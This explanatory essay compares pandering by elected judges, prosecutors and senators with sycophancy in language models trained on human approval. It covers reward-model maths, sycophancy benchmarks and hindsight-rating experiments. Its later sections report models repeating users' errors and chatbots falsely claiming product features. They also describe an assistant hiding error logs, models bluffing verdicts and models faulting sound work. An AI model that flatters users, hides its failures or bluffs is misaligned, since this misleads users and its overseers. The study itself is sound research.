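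Three further comparisons support the same conclusion. Judges about to retire showed no increase in their last term, although they had in earlier terms. Sentences for lesser crimes, which newspapers seldom cover, showed no clear increase. Sentences in neighboring Oregon, where judges stand for election every six years, didn't follow Washington's election calendar. Berdejó and Yuchtman also found that the types of case and the time from charge to sentence stayed roughly constant over the term, so lawyers don't seem to have been moving cases around to get a kinder judge.

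The judges were responding to a small danger. They filed for re-election 456 times and drew a primary opponent only 39 times. But we would also expect most judges to survive if they were avoiding decisions that attract opponents, as Huber and Gordon point out about the judges they studied.

### Do judges do this everywhere?

These results come from states that researchers chose to study. In *Rules Versus Norms*, Dippel and Poyker (2021) applied the same method to records they collected from ten states. They confirmed longer sentences before elections in Washington, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, which earlier research had covered, but found no statistically significant effect in the other seven.

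The table gives their estimates for serious crimes, with 95% margins of error calculated from one of their two sets of standard errors.

| State | How sitting judges keep their seats | Extra months just before an election | Margin of error | Elections with a challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Yes-or-no vote | 15.2 | ±10 | 34% |
| Alabama | Partisan election | 4.4 | ±18 | 31% |
| Washington | Nonpartisan election | 4.3 | ±11 | 32% |
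| Tennessee | Partisan election | 3.8 | ±15 | 37% |
| North Carolina | Nonpartisan election | 3.0 | ±2 | 38% |
| Minnesota | Nonpartisan election | 2.6 | ±5 | 10% |
| Georgia | Nonpartisan election | 1.0 | ±7 | 13% |
| Kentucky | Nonpartisan election | 0.3 | ±18 | 33% |
| Colorado | Yes-or-no vote | −0.5 | ±22 | 27% |
| Virginia | Reappointment by the legislature | −7.7 | ±14 | 0% |

(Pennsylvania's last figure blends contested first elections with the share of "no" votes in later ones.)

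Most of the margins of error are too wide for the table to show that judges in Alabama or Tennessee behave differently from those in Washington. Washington's result is significant only with the other set of standard errors, and it doesn't differ significantly from any other state's. Dippel and Poyker conclude that judges sentence more harshly before elections where local custom allows lawyers to run against a sitting judge. In their pooled analysis, the presence of challengers predicts the effect better than the formal rules do. But incumbents in Kentucky and Tennessee face challengers about as often as those in Washington, so ten states are too few to confirm this explanation.

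Prosecutors behave similarly. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that an election year raises prison admissions by as much as replacing a typical district attorney, the elected local prosecutor, with one tougher than about 80% of those in the state. The effect is larger in contested elections, and it shrank between 1986 and 2006, while the American public was becoming less punitive. That decline suggests that prosecutors were responding to public opinion and weren't simply busier in election years.

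### What voters see of a sentence

Under the simplest version of the competence model, these judges should defy public opinion, because they are nearly certain to keep their seats and popular presidents in the same position defied opinion more. Huber and Gordon's explanation for why they don't is that voters find out about some mistakes and not others. Newspapers report it when a judge releases a robber early and he robs again, but nobody learns what a man imprisoned for two years longer than necessary would have done if he had been free. A Chicago judge lost an election bid in 1986 after he acquitted a defendant accused of attacking a police officer.

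In the competence model, this kind of unequal visibility makes an official who is ahead pander more. The failures of a president's budget are rarely so easy to trace to one decision. That may be why popular presidents are bolder than safe judges, though no study has tested this directly.

Voters who know more about a case may be less likely to want a harsher sentence. Surveys regularly find that more than 80% of Americans think courts are too lenient. But Huber and Gordon cite an experiment by Julian Roberts and a colleague in which people read either a newspaper account of a sentence or a fuller account of the court proceedings. Almost everyone who read the newspaper account wanted a tougher sentence, while far fewer of the others thought it too lenient. If that holds generally, a judge who follows the newspaper readers is pandering in the strict sense, because many of them would want something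 different if they knew what he knows. Berdejó and Yuchtman decline to say which of their judges' sentences were right, but they object that two people who committed the same crime can get different sentences because they were sentenced on different dates.

Huber and Gordon's theory implies that judges only become harsher. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania sentencing data, but they argue that judges want to correct their reputations before an election. They report evidence that judges with a record of light sentences become harsher and those with a record of severe sentences become milder.

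Both findings could be true of the average sentence, since sentences would lengthen overall if most judges had lenient reputations to correct. But they have different implications for a severe judge, who has no reason to change if voters notice only leniency, and does have one if voters think he is too severe. Some drift back towards the middle would happen by chance, because a run of unusually harsh sentences seldom lasts. The important part of the result is therefore that judges reverse themselves more as an election approaches.

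### Senators, governors and trade

Legislators' votes on trade offer evidence on Shotts's suggestion that politicians who know the case for free trade support it less as elections approach. American senators serve six-year terms and a third of them stand every two years, so on any bill some will face voters within two years and others will not. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, used these staggered elections to study 29 congressional votes on trade liberalisation between 1973 and 2005.

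Conconi and colleagues found that US senators in the last two years of a term were about eight percentage points less likely to support trade liberalisation than those in the first two. Average support was around 84%. The gap was about nine points when they compared votes by the same senator. Senators in those last two years voted much like members of the House of Representatives, who stand every two years and so are never far from an election. In her first term as a senator for New York, Hillary Clinton voted for four trade bills in the first four years and against two in the last two.

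A senator who changes position this way has partly revealed what he thinks, which the study of presidents couldn't observe. He probably doesn't sincerely turn against free trade every sixth year. The gap remained after Conconi and colleagues allowed for campaign contributions from business and labour, which makes it less likely that his early vote reflects an obligation to donors rather than his own judgement. The gap also appeared among senators from states where most workers in trade-exposed industries were in exporting ones. Voters there would mostly have gained from liberalisation, so pandering is a more natural explanation for those senators than discipline.

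The effect disappeared among retiring senators and among those in safe seats. The result for retiring senators supports the view that elections cause the change. The safe-seat result is weaker evidence, because Conconi and colleagues counted a seat as safe only if the senator had last won it by more than 60 percentage points, and such senators cast only about one vote in twenty.

Officials don't retire at random, and those who stay for a second term differ from newcomers in experience as well as incentives. Term limits help to separate the two. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), by James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose, compares American governors in states that have allowed one term with governors in states that have allowed two. First-term governors have the same experience whether or not they can run again, so a difference between those who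 can and those who can't reflects the incentive. Governors in a second and final term have the same incentive as those limited to one term, so a difference between these groups reflects experience and voters' decision to reelect the second-term governors.

Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, both under governors who could run again and under governors whom voters had already re-elected. These results are better evidence about effort than about pandering, because informed voters would also want faster growth, and lower taxes may be good policy or merely popular.

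Conconi and colleagues also mention two studies of legislators who received longer or shorter terms by lottery, one in Arkansas and Texas and the other in Argentina. Because the terms were assigned at random, the two groups should have been alike to begin with. Legislators with longer terms performed better on measures such as attendance and the number of bills they sponsored, but neither measure shows whether they defied their voters more.

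### Death sentences and job security

If elections push judges towards the popular side, appointing them might protect their independence. The Death Penalty Information Center cites a Reuters study in which state supreme court justices who had run against other candidates voted to reverse 11% of death sentences, the lowest rate of any group, while appointed justices voted to reverse substantially more. Simple comparisons like this suggest that appointment helps, but states that elect judges differ from those that don't in many other ways, which might also explain the gap.

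Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly (2014), in *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, made a more careful comparison using 12,777 votes by state supreme court judges in 2,078 capital cases between 1980 and 2006. A majority of the public supported the death penalty in every state and year that produced a case, so upholding the sentence was always the popular action. Several states changed how they chose judges during the period, so the researchers could compare the same judge's votes under different rules.

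They found that when only a bare majority supported the death penalty, judges in nonpartisan elections were 35 to 45 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence than judges in partisan ones. The 35-point figure is for individual judges whose state switched between the two kinds of election. Yet lawyers' organisations have long favoured nonpartisan elections as less political.

Canes-Wrone and colleagues explain this by whether the ballot shows party labels. A voter who sees a label already has a reason to choose a candidate, so an advertisement about one ruling may not change his mind. Without a label, the advertisement may be all he knows about the candidate. That case resembles Maskin and Tirole's model, where a single choice decides what voters think of an official.

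They also split the period at November 1986, when California's voters removed Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues after a campaign against their votes in death penalty cases. This was the first such campaign to unseat a state supreme court judge.

| How judges keep their seats | 1980 to 1986 | 1987 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan election | No clear response to the level of public support | Upheld more often as support rose |
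| Nonpartisan election | Much like partisan elections | Upheld about 80% of the time, even when the majority was narrow |
| Appointment through a commission, then a yes-or-no vote | Upheld less often than under either kind of election | Upheld more often than in partisan elections when opinion was divided, though this result is less secure |
| Reappointment by the legislature or governor | No clear response to the level of public support | Upheld more often as support rose, much as in partisan elections |

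The commission system lost its protective effect even though its rules didn't change. Judges had always faced a yes-or-no vote, but after 1986 they knew voters might use it to remove them. Reappointment offered no more protection than a partisan election, presumably because the politicians who decide it answer to the same voters. Most of the votes in the reappointment data come from Virginia and South Carolina, so the finding may not apply to other ways of reappointing judges.

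Earlier findings were more favourable to appointment. The Death Penalty Information Center quotes a study which found that public support for capital punishment had no measurable effect on state supreme courts whose members don't face election. Canes-Wrone and colleagues cover a much longer period and separate systems that other researchers had combined, which is a reason to prefer their answer. But their study can't show what complete insulation would achieve, because judges in all four systems it covers must win someone's approval again, unlike the "judge" in Maskin and Tirole's model.

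Timing also had a smaller effect here than in the trial courts. After 1986, being within two years of an election or reappointment made a judge about three percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence. Before then, it made no detectable difference. Judges approaching compulsory retirement voted much as they had before. Supreme court rulings stay on the public record, and an opponent can quote an old one, so a judge may have to think about the next campaign throughout his term.

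### Using polls to choose words

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that politicians usually settle on a policy for their own reasons, rather than to follow public opinion, and then use polls to find the words that will sell it. Their main case is President Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994. Clinton's advisers polled heavily, but Jacobs and Shapiro conclude that the advisers had already chosen the plan's main features and used the polls mostly to work out how to present it.

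If this is the usual practice, polling isn't evidence of pandering, and some of the agreement between policy and opinion comes from politicians changing the public's mind. If presidents let polls decide their policies, agreement on the budget should be higher than 51%. But Jacobs and Shapiro accept that an approaching presidential election moves politicians back towards public opinion, so their claim conflicts less with the studies of timing than the title suggests. It also applies less to judges, who can't campaign for public support for each sentence they impose.

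A politician may be able to defy public opinion without persuading anyone. Griffin, in *Policy Alternatives and Political Leadership*, suggests that once a president has acted, voters judge an unpopular policy against whatever they think would replace it, so they may tolerate it without coming to like it. He planned to test this by interviewing the same voters repeatedly from the spring of 2025, as a new administration introduced its policies. If Griffin is right, an official who acts first can sometimes defy the public without losing much support, even when no evidence that the decision was right will arrive before the election.

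### Which of the three factors has the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for the effect of time horizon. The law fixes election dates in advance, the same people behave differently as those dates approach, and in Washington the change ended once a deadline had removed the threat of losing office. Retiring judges and senators show no such change, which suggests that the wish to stay in office explains the change in the others. Experimental support is weaker. In Woon's laboratory game, more than doubling the value of re-election hardly changed how often politicians pandered, though his players had only a short time to learn.

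The switches between kinds of ballot are good evidence that officials respond to how much voters will learn about them from a single decision. It is much less clear whether officials are trying to look well-intentioned or competent. A judge who fears seeming soft on crime could be worried about either, and the study of presidents, which fits the competence model best, has the fewest independent cases.

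Outcome observability matters most in the models, but the evidence for it is the weakest. None of these studies changed the chance that voters would learn whether a decision was right before they judged the official, and neither did Woon's experiment or the publication of the Federal Reserve's transcripts.

Making an unpopular decision long before an election isn't always safer. Shotts argues that it is, because the results have time to appear, and that may be true of trade. In sentencing, the extra time can hurt the judge. A robber who gets one year in prison at the start of a judge's ten-year term has about nine years in which to commit another crime and embarrass the judge before the vote. A robber who gets the same sentence a month before the vote will still be in prison on election day. If judges feared only the results of leniency, they would be harshest early in the term. They are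 in fact harshest at the end, which suggests that they care more about how the sentence looks to voters at the time.

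## How does training on approval teach an AI to agree?

The people who rate a chatbot's answers in training usually judge them before anyone knows their consequences, much as voters seem to judge criminal sentences. If raters sometimes prefer answers that endorse a user's mistake, training can make such answers more common.

### From comparisons to scores

The reward model turns raters' choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer. Developers usually assume that the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If people split evenly, the gap is 0. If 73% prefer one answer, that answer scores about one unit higher.

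Raters who care only about the truth can still score agreement higher than correction. Suppose a user believes something false, 70% of raters share the belief, and each rater picks the answer she thinks is true. The agreeing answer then scores 0.85 higher than the correction. Maskin and Tirole's voters, who also want the right action but can't check which one it is, make the same kind of mistake.

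### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters sometimes prefer agreeable wrong answers. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to each, one explaining why the user was wrong and one agreeing persuasively. The workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were rating replies to someone else, so a liking for flattery can't easily explain their choices.

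The reward model Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2 made similar errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time, though probably partly because it favored fuller answers.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

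More recent work suggests that much of this preference is harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to the Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two models' answers) and Community Alignment (a dataset of ratings from five countries). The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

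| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Wrong, about moral or personal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, people favoured agreement with correct factual claims more than agreement in general, as they should. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

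Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because they then share any misconception in it. The comparison of the three datasets fits this conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't settle whether the conjecture is right.

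Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these data, so they can't say how much sycophancy the ratings would produce. They warn that rewarding a model even for agreeing with correct claims might teach it to agree in general.

### How training multiplies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out how a gap in scores changes a model's behaviour. A developer trains the model to earn more reward, but limits how far it moves from the starting model, the version before this stage of training. A higher optimisation strength, *k*, allows more movement. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting model's chance of giving each answer by e^(*kr*), where *r* is that answer's reward, then rescales the chances so they add up to one.

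Now take a user who has stated a false belief. Let *g* be the chance that the starting model agrees with it. Let *A* be the average weight of the agreeing answers it might give, and *C* the average weight of its corrections. Then

change in agreement = *g*(1 − *g*)(*A* − *C*) / (*gA* + (1 − *g*)*C*).

The sign depends only on *A* − *C*, so training raises agreement exactly when agreeing answers score higher than corrections on this exponential scale. The term *g*(1 − *g*) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. The denominator rescales the result by the average weight of all the model's answers.

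Suppose that *k* is 1 and that every agreeing answer scores one unit more than every correction. *A* is then 2.72 times *C*. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the formula gives an increase of 0.21 × 1.72/1.52, or 0.24, so agreement rises to 54%. If the starting model assigns the truth a high probability and agrees 2% of the time, agreement rises to 5%.

| Agreement before training | After, *k* = 1 | After, *k* = 3 |
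|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 30% | 54% | 90% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident. The right-hand column shows that this holds only when optimisation is weak. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor regardless of the starting model's confidence, so a large enough factor makes agreement likely even if it was very unlikely before training.

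A gap of one unit is also large, since 73% of raters would prefer the agreeing answer. If agreeing raised that share only six points above 50%, the effect Sharma and colleagues found for the strongest features, the gap would be about 0.24. With *k* at 1, the rate of agreement would rise from 30% to only 35%.

When scores vary, the exponential scale means that more optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, unusually well written, scores 2. Corrections score lower on average, and with *k* at 1 agreement rises from 30% to 42%. With *k* at 3 it falls to 17%, because strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, which are all corrections.

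The formula describes an ideal in which training finds the best behaviour for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns on one question can spread to others. This is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues' warning about well-deserved agreement matters.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions where the user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

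They then had a different model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers, agreement rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

The sorting experiment is a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another model's. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. The researchers got the two kinds of answer by instructing a model either to support the user or to be accurate, and the reward models may have been responding to the warmer tone of the supportive answers. One printed prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is nothing to correct.

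The earlier results from Claude 2 are mixed, which is consistent with the formula. When Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers agreed with users' wrong suggestions less often. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training must contribute too.

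AI judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that they expected to encourage sycophancy, and had an AI write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small language model to score well on its guide and another to score well on a guide for the opposite value.

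After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. But it was small, given that the values were chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions.

### Selection without calculation

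In the political models, an official panders only once the value of re-election passes some threshold. Training has no such threshold, because any reward advantage for agreeing makes agreement somewhat more common, even if the AI has no understanding of why. The strength of optimisation has roughly the same effect as the official's desire to stay in office, but the developer sets it.

The result can still be pandering in the strict sense. Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots to analyse famous poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. The chatbots could all name the right poet when asked directly, but they often repeated the user's mistake without correcting it. They had the correct information and left it out of their answers, whether or not anything in them weighed the consequences of giving it.

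A rater who can't check a correction tends to mark it down, just as a voter who can't check an unpopular decision tends to dismiss the official who made it. Training and elections can therefore both reward going along with the judge's mistakes. But approval can also push a model towards the truth, as an election can push a badly motivated official towards the right action. It mostly does so on the 60% to 70% of prompts where Shapira and colleagues found that corrections scored at least as well as agreement on average. The same paper derives a penalty that would cancel the push towards agreement on the remaining prompts.

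Voters in the political models use a decision to work out what kind of official they have. A rater, however, can like an answer for its warmth or polish without concluding anything about the model that wrote it, so this account of how approval produces agreement doesn't involve reputation.

### When is changing an answer a fault?

Many tests of sycophancy, like the "Are you sure?" test, pressure a model and count how often its answer changes. In Sharma and colleagues' version, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

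*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once plainly and once with a confident false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-5 adopted the false answer 4% of the time, GPT-4 80%, and the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, 94%.

But an objection is also evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose users dispute 60% of a model's wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. If the model gave its answer a 70% chance of being right, an objection should lower that to 28%, and the model should reconsider. If it started at 98%, the objection should lower it only to 89%, and the model should keep its answer. A model that never changed its answer would handle the first case badly.

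An experienced physician's opinion is even better evidence, since real physicians are usually right about medicine. Following that opinion counts as a failure in this test only because every claim in the test is false. GPT-4's 80% includes 17 percentage points from cases where its first answer was already wrong and the expert's opinion only moved it to a different wrong answer.

A model that gives way to a user sometimes corrects a mistake. Celebi and colleagues describe an earlier test, SycEval, in which models gave way about 58% of the time, and most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. A developer who trained a model to resist all pressure would also lose those corrections.

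### Holding the evidence fixed

The Pander Score avoids much of this difficulty by varying what the user believes while trying to keep the evidence the same. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, took 349 claims on subjects from nutrition to history. They had AI models write roughly 32 realistic messages on each claim, some as believers, some as sceptics and some as people with no view, and discarded messages that offered substantive new evidence.

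Two AI judges then estimated how likely the writer of each message seemed to think the claim was, and how likely the reply made it sound. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

log-odds in the reply = constant + *b* × log-odds in the user's message.

The constant accounts for how plausible the claim is, so *b* measures only how much the reply follows the user. The Pander Score is the average *b* across claims, multiplied by 100. For example, suppose a model with a score of 28 would give a neutral user even odds on a claim. Its replies would suggest a 40% chance to a user who thinks the claim 20% likely and a 60% chance to one who thinks it 80% likely, so both replies can't be its best estimate.

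Botas and colleagues scored conversations separately from instructions, such as a doctor's request for a report supporting a discharge that the patient's symptoms don't justify. They kept only requests where going along with a false assumption would clearly let someone down. A model can pass by doing the task and pointing out the problem. When asked to write health signs that included an exaggerated figure, Claude Fable 5 wrote the signs and corrected the figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

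These are the August 2026 scores for each developer's flagship model.

| Model | Developer | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | +28 | +70 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | +18 | +45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | +14 | +34 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | +7 | +24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | +1 | +19 |

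Every model goes along with the user more when it has a task to complete. Claude Fable 5 hardly panders in conversation, but when given a task it panders about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters more as people hand over whole pieces of work, because a false assumption can then end up in a document that the user never discusses with the model.

A model's average score can be near zero because positive and negative scores cancel out. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored +17 on moral claims and +11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science and −6 on nutrition. A negative score means its replies lean away from whatever the user believes, which is no more truthful than leaning towards it. With about 50 claims in each subject, some of these differences may be noise. But all eight flagship models scored highest on moral claims, where it is least clear that agreeing with the user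 means suppressing a fact.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. When Botas and colleagues used one AI judge instead of the other, instruction scores moved by 6 to 34 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Batzner and colleagues list the biases of AI judges among the main weaknesses of automated tests. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that repeated the same falsehood to everyone would get a perfect score of zero. It covers only single messages in English, sent to models without the memory or special instructions that a consumer chatbot may have.

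Memory of a user appears to increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them older than those in the table, with and without a one-paragraph description of an invented user. Placing the description just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect, which suggests that the models were using clues about what this particular user believed. Even without a description, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

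Developers also report on sycophancy in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest Pander Score of the 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested, at −4 in conversation and +12 under instruction. It already pandered little about facts in conversation, so Anthropic was probably measuring something broader, such as undeserved praise. The card also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

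## Does an AI become more truthful when approval is given after the outcome is known?

In the political models, an official has much less reason to pander if voters will probably learn the truth before they judge him. The closest equivalent for an AI is to delay the rating until the user has acted on the advice and seen what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small chatbots that advised customers, and the customers made much better decisions.

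### Ratings that rest on a forecast

A customer will be pleased to hear from a chatbot that a cheap television has 8K resolution, whether or not it's true. If she rates the chatbot right away, her rating reflects how well she expects the purchase to turn out, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training on such ratings can therefore reward the chatbot for raising her hopes instead of helping her.

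When a customer rates the chatbot after the outcome is known, her rating depends on what she got. The chatbot can still affect the rating by changing what she buys, which is the purpose of advice, but no longer by changing what she expects from a purchase.

How much delayed approval helps depends on how raters treat bad news. Suppose a customer gives 5 for good news she believes, 3 for an honest "none of these has 8K", and 1 if she finds out that the chatbot misled her. If the chance that she finds out before rating is *q*, a false claim gets an average rating of 5 − 4*q*, which is higher than the honest answer's rating until *q* reaches one half. If she gives honest bad news only 2, *q* has to reach three quarters.

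Real outcomes take time to appear, and it would be unethical to let people come to harm just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore use another AI model to simulate what the user would do and what would follow, and show the result to the rater. They argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by encouraging false hopes.

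### Selling televisions

The chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, though its information was sometimes incomplete. The customer knew at most the prices and had one essential requirement.

Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable one scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77.

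The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models released by Meta. A larger Llama model played the customer, the rater and the simulator, so even ordinary RLHF trained the chatbots on an AI's imitation of human ratings. The imitation seems to have been good, since the larger model picked the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten test scenarios.

One version of Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. When raters learned whether the product met the requirement before giving their ratings, training produced a chatbot with a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18.

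Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which was the measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
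|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better one. However, the participants were spending imaginary money in a study that took about five minutes, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance for ten scenarios.

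The improvement barely carried over to sycophancy. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 (lower is better). Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and hindsight training lowered it to 0.667. Customers in the training data mostly asked about products they knew nothing about, so the chatbot had little practice contradicting someone who already held a view. Hindsight training did more for accuracy, raising the average score on four tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50.

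A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what training on immediate ratings had done to Llama-3-8B. The study varied the information the chatbot had about the cheapest product. When that information showed that the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the rate at which the chatbot falsely claimed the feature was there rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

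The researchers also asked the model about the facts in multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it gave each answer. Training changed these probabilities far less than it changed what the model told customers. The cases where the feature was missing therefore fit the strict definition of pandering well.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also fail to see what an AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed this problem, using the example of an assistant that installs software. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can run a command that hides error messages.

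Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, because she can't fix a fault she doesn't know about. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. If the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is *h*, she scores an empty log at −6*h*. She scores a visible error at −5, so training rewards hiding errors unless *h* is above five sixths. But a rater that suspicious would also give an assistant that sensibly left the installation alone a lower score than one that tried and openly failed.

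Lang and colleagues call hiding the error "deceptive inflation", because it makes the assistant's work look better than it is. They call the opposite fault "overjustification", where the assistant does something wasteful to prove that it did well. For example, it might print a long log that the user doesn't want, to keep her from suspecting that it did nothing. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, and the top-rated behaviour isn't truly the best, then the top-rated behaviour must involve at least one of these faults.

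A developer could try to account for what raters can't see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where standard training went wrong. But the developer would have to know what raters believe when they see an empty log, and even then the ratings may not contain enough information. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the developer can't learn from the ratings how much the user would mind the suppression.

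The same weakness appeared in the hindsight experiment. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, priced at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 model had them. She bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. Raters in this version saw only how the chosen product turned out, so the chatbot could still mislead customers about the other products without losing approval.

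### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer can check the answer immediately. A program can verify a formal proof, compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. When training uses such checks, *q* is close to 1, as long as the checks cover everything that matters.

Often the outcome can confirm only one of the possible answers. Suppose a user asks whether her code is correct. If the AI reports a bug and gives an input that triggers it, a program can confirm this. If the AI says the code is correct, tests can't prove it, because they may have missed a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what models learn when the reward depends on accepting one verdict without proof.

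Let *b* be the reward for saying "correct", *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the model's example of a bug works. On a faulty program, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*, so honesty should survive when

*pr*/*b* > 1.

If *r* is 1 and *p* is 0.7, honesty earns more reward than bluffing when *b* is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on small models that solved logic puzzles, checked code, or could answer "I don't know" to maths questions. No model trained above the threshold mostly bluffed by the end. Just below it, some models stayed honest because practice improved their success rate before bluffing took over. When the researchers instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, every model below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. On the easier logic puzzles, a simple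 test of a collapsed model's internal activity could still recover the right answer.

Too large a reward for finding bugs also did harm. When *pr*/*b* was 3, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. Rewarding an AI heavily for unwelcome verdicts can therefore produce something like fake leadership, in which it finds fault with sound work.

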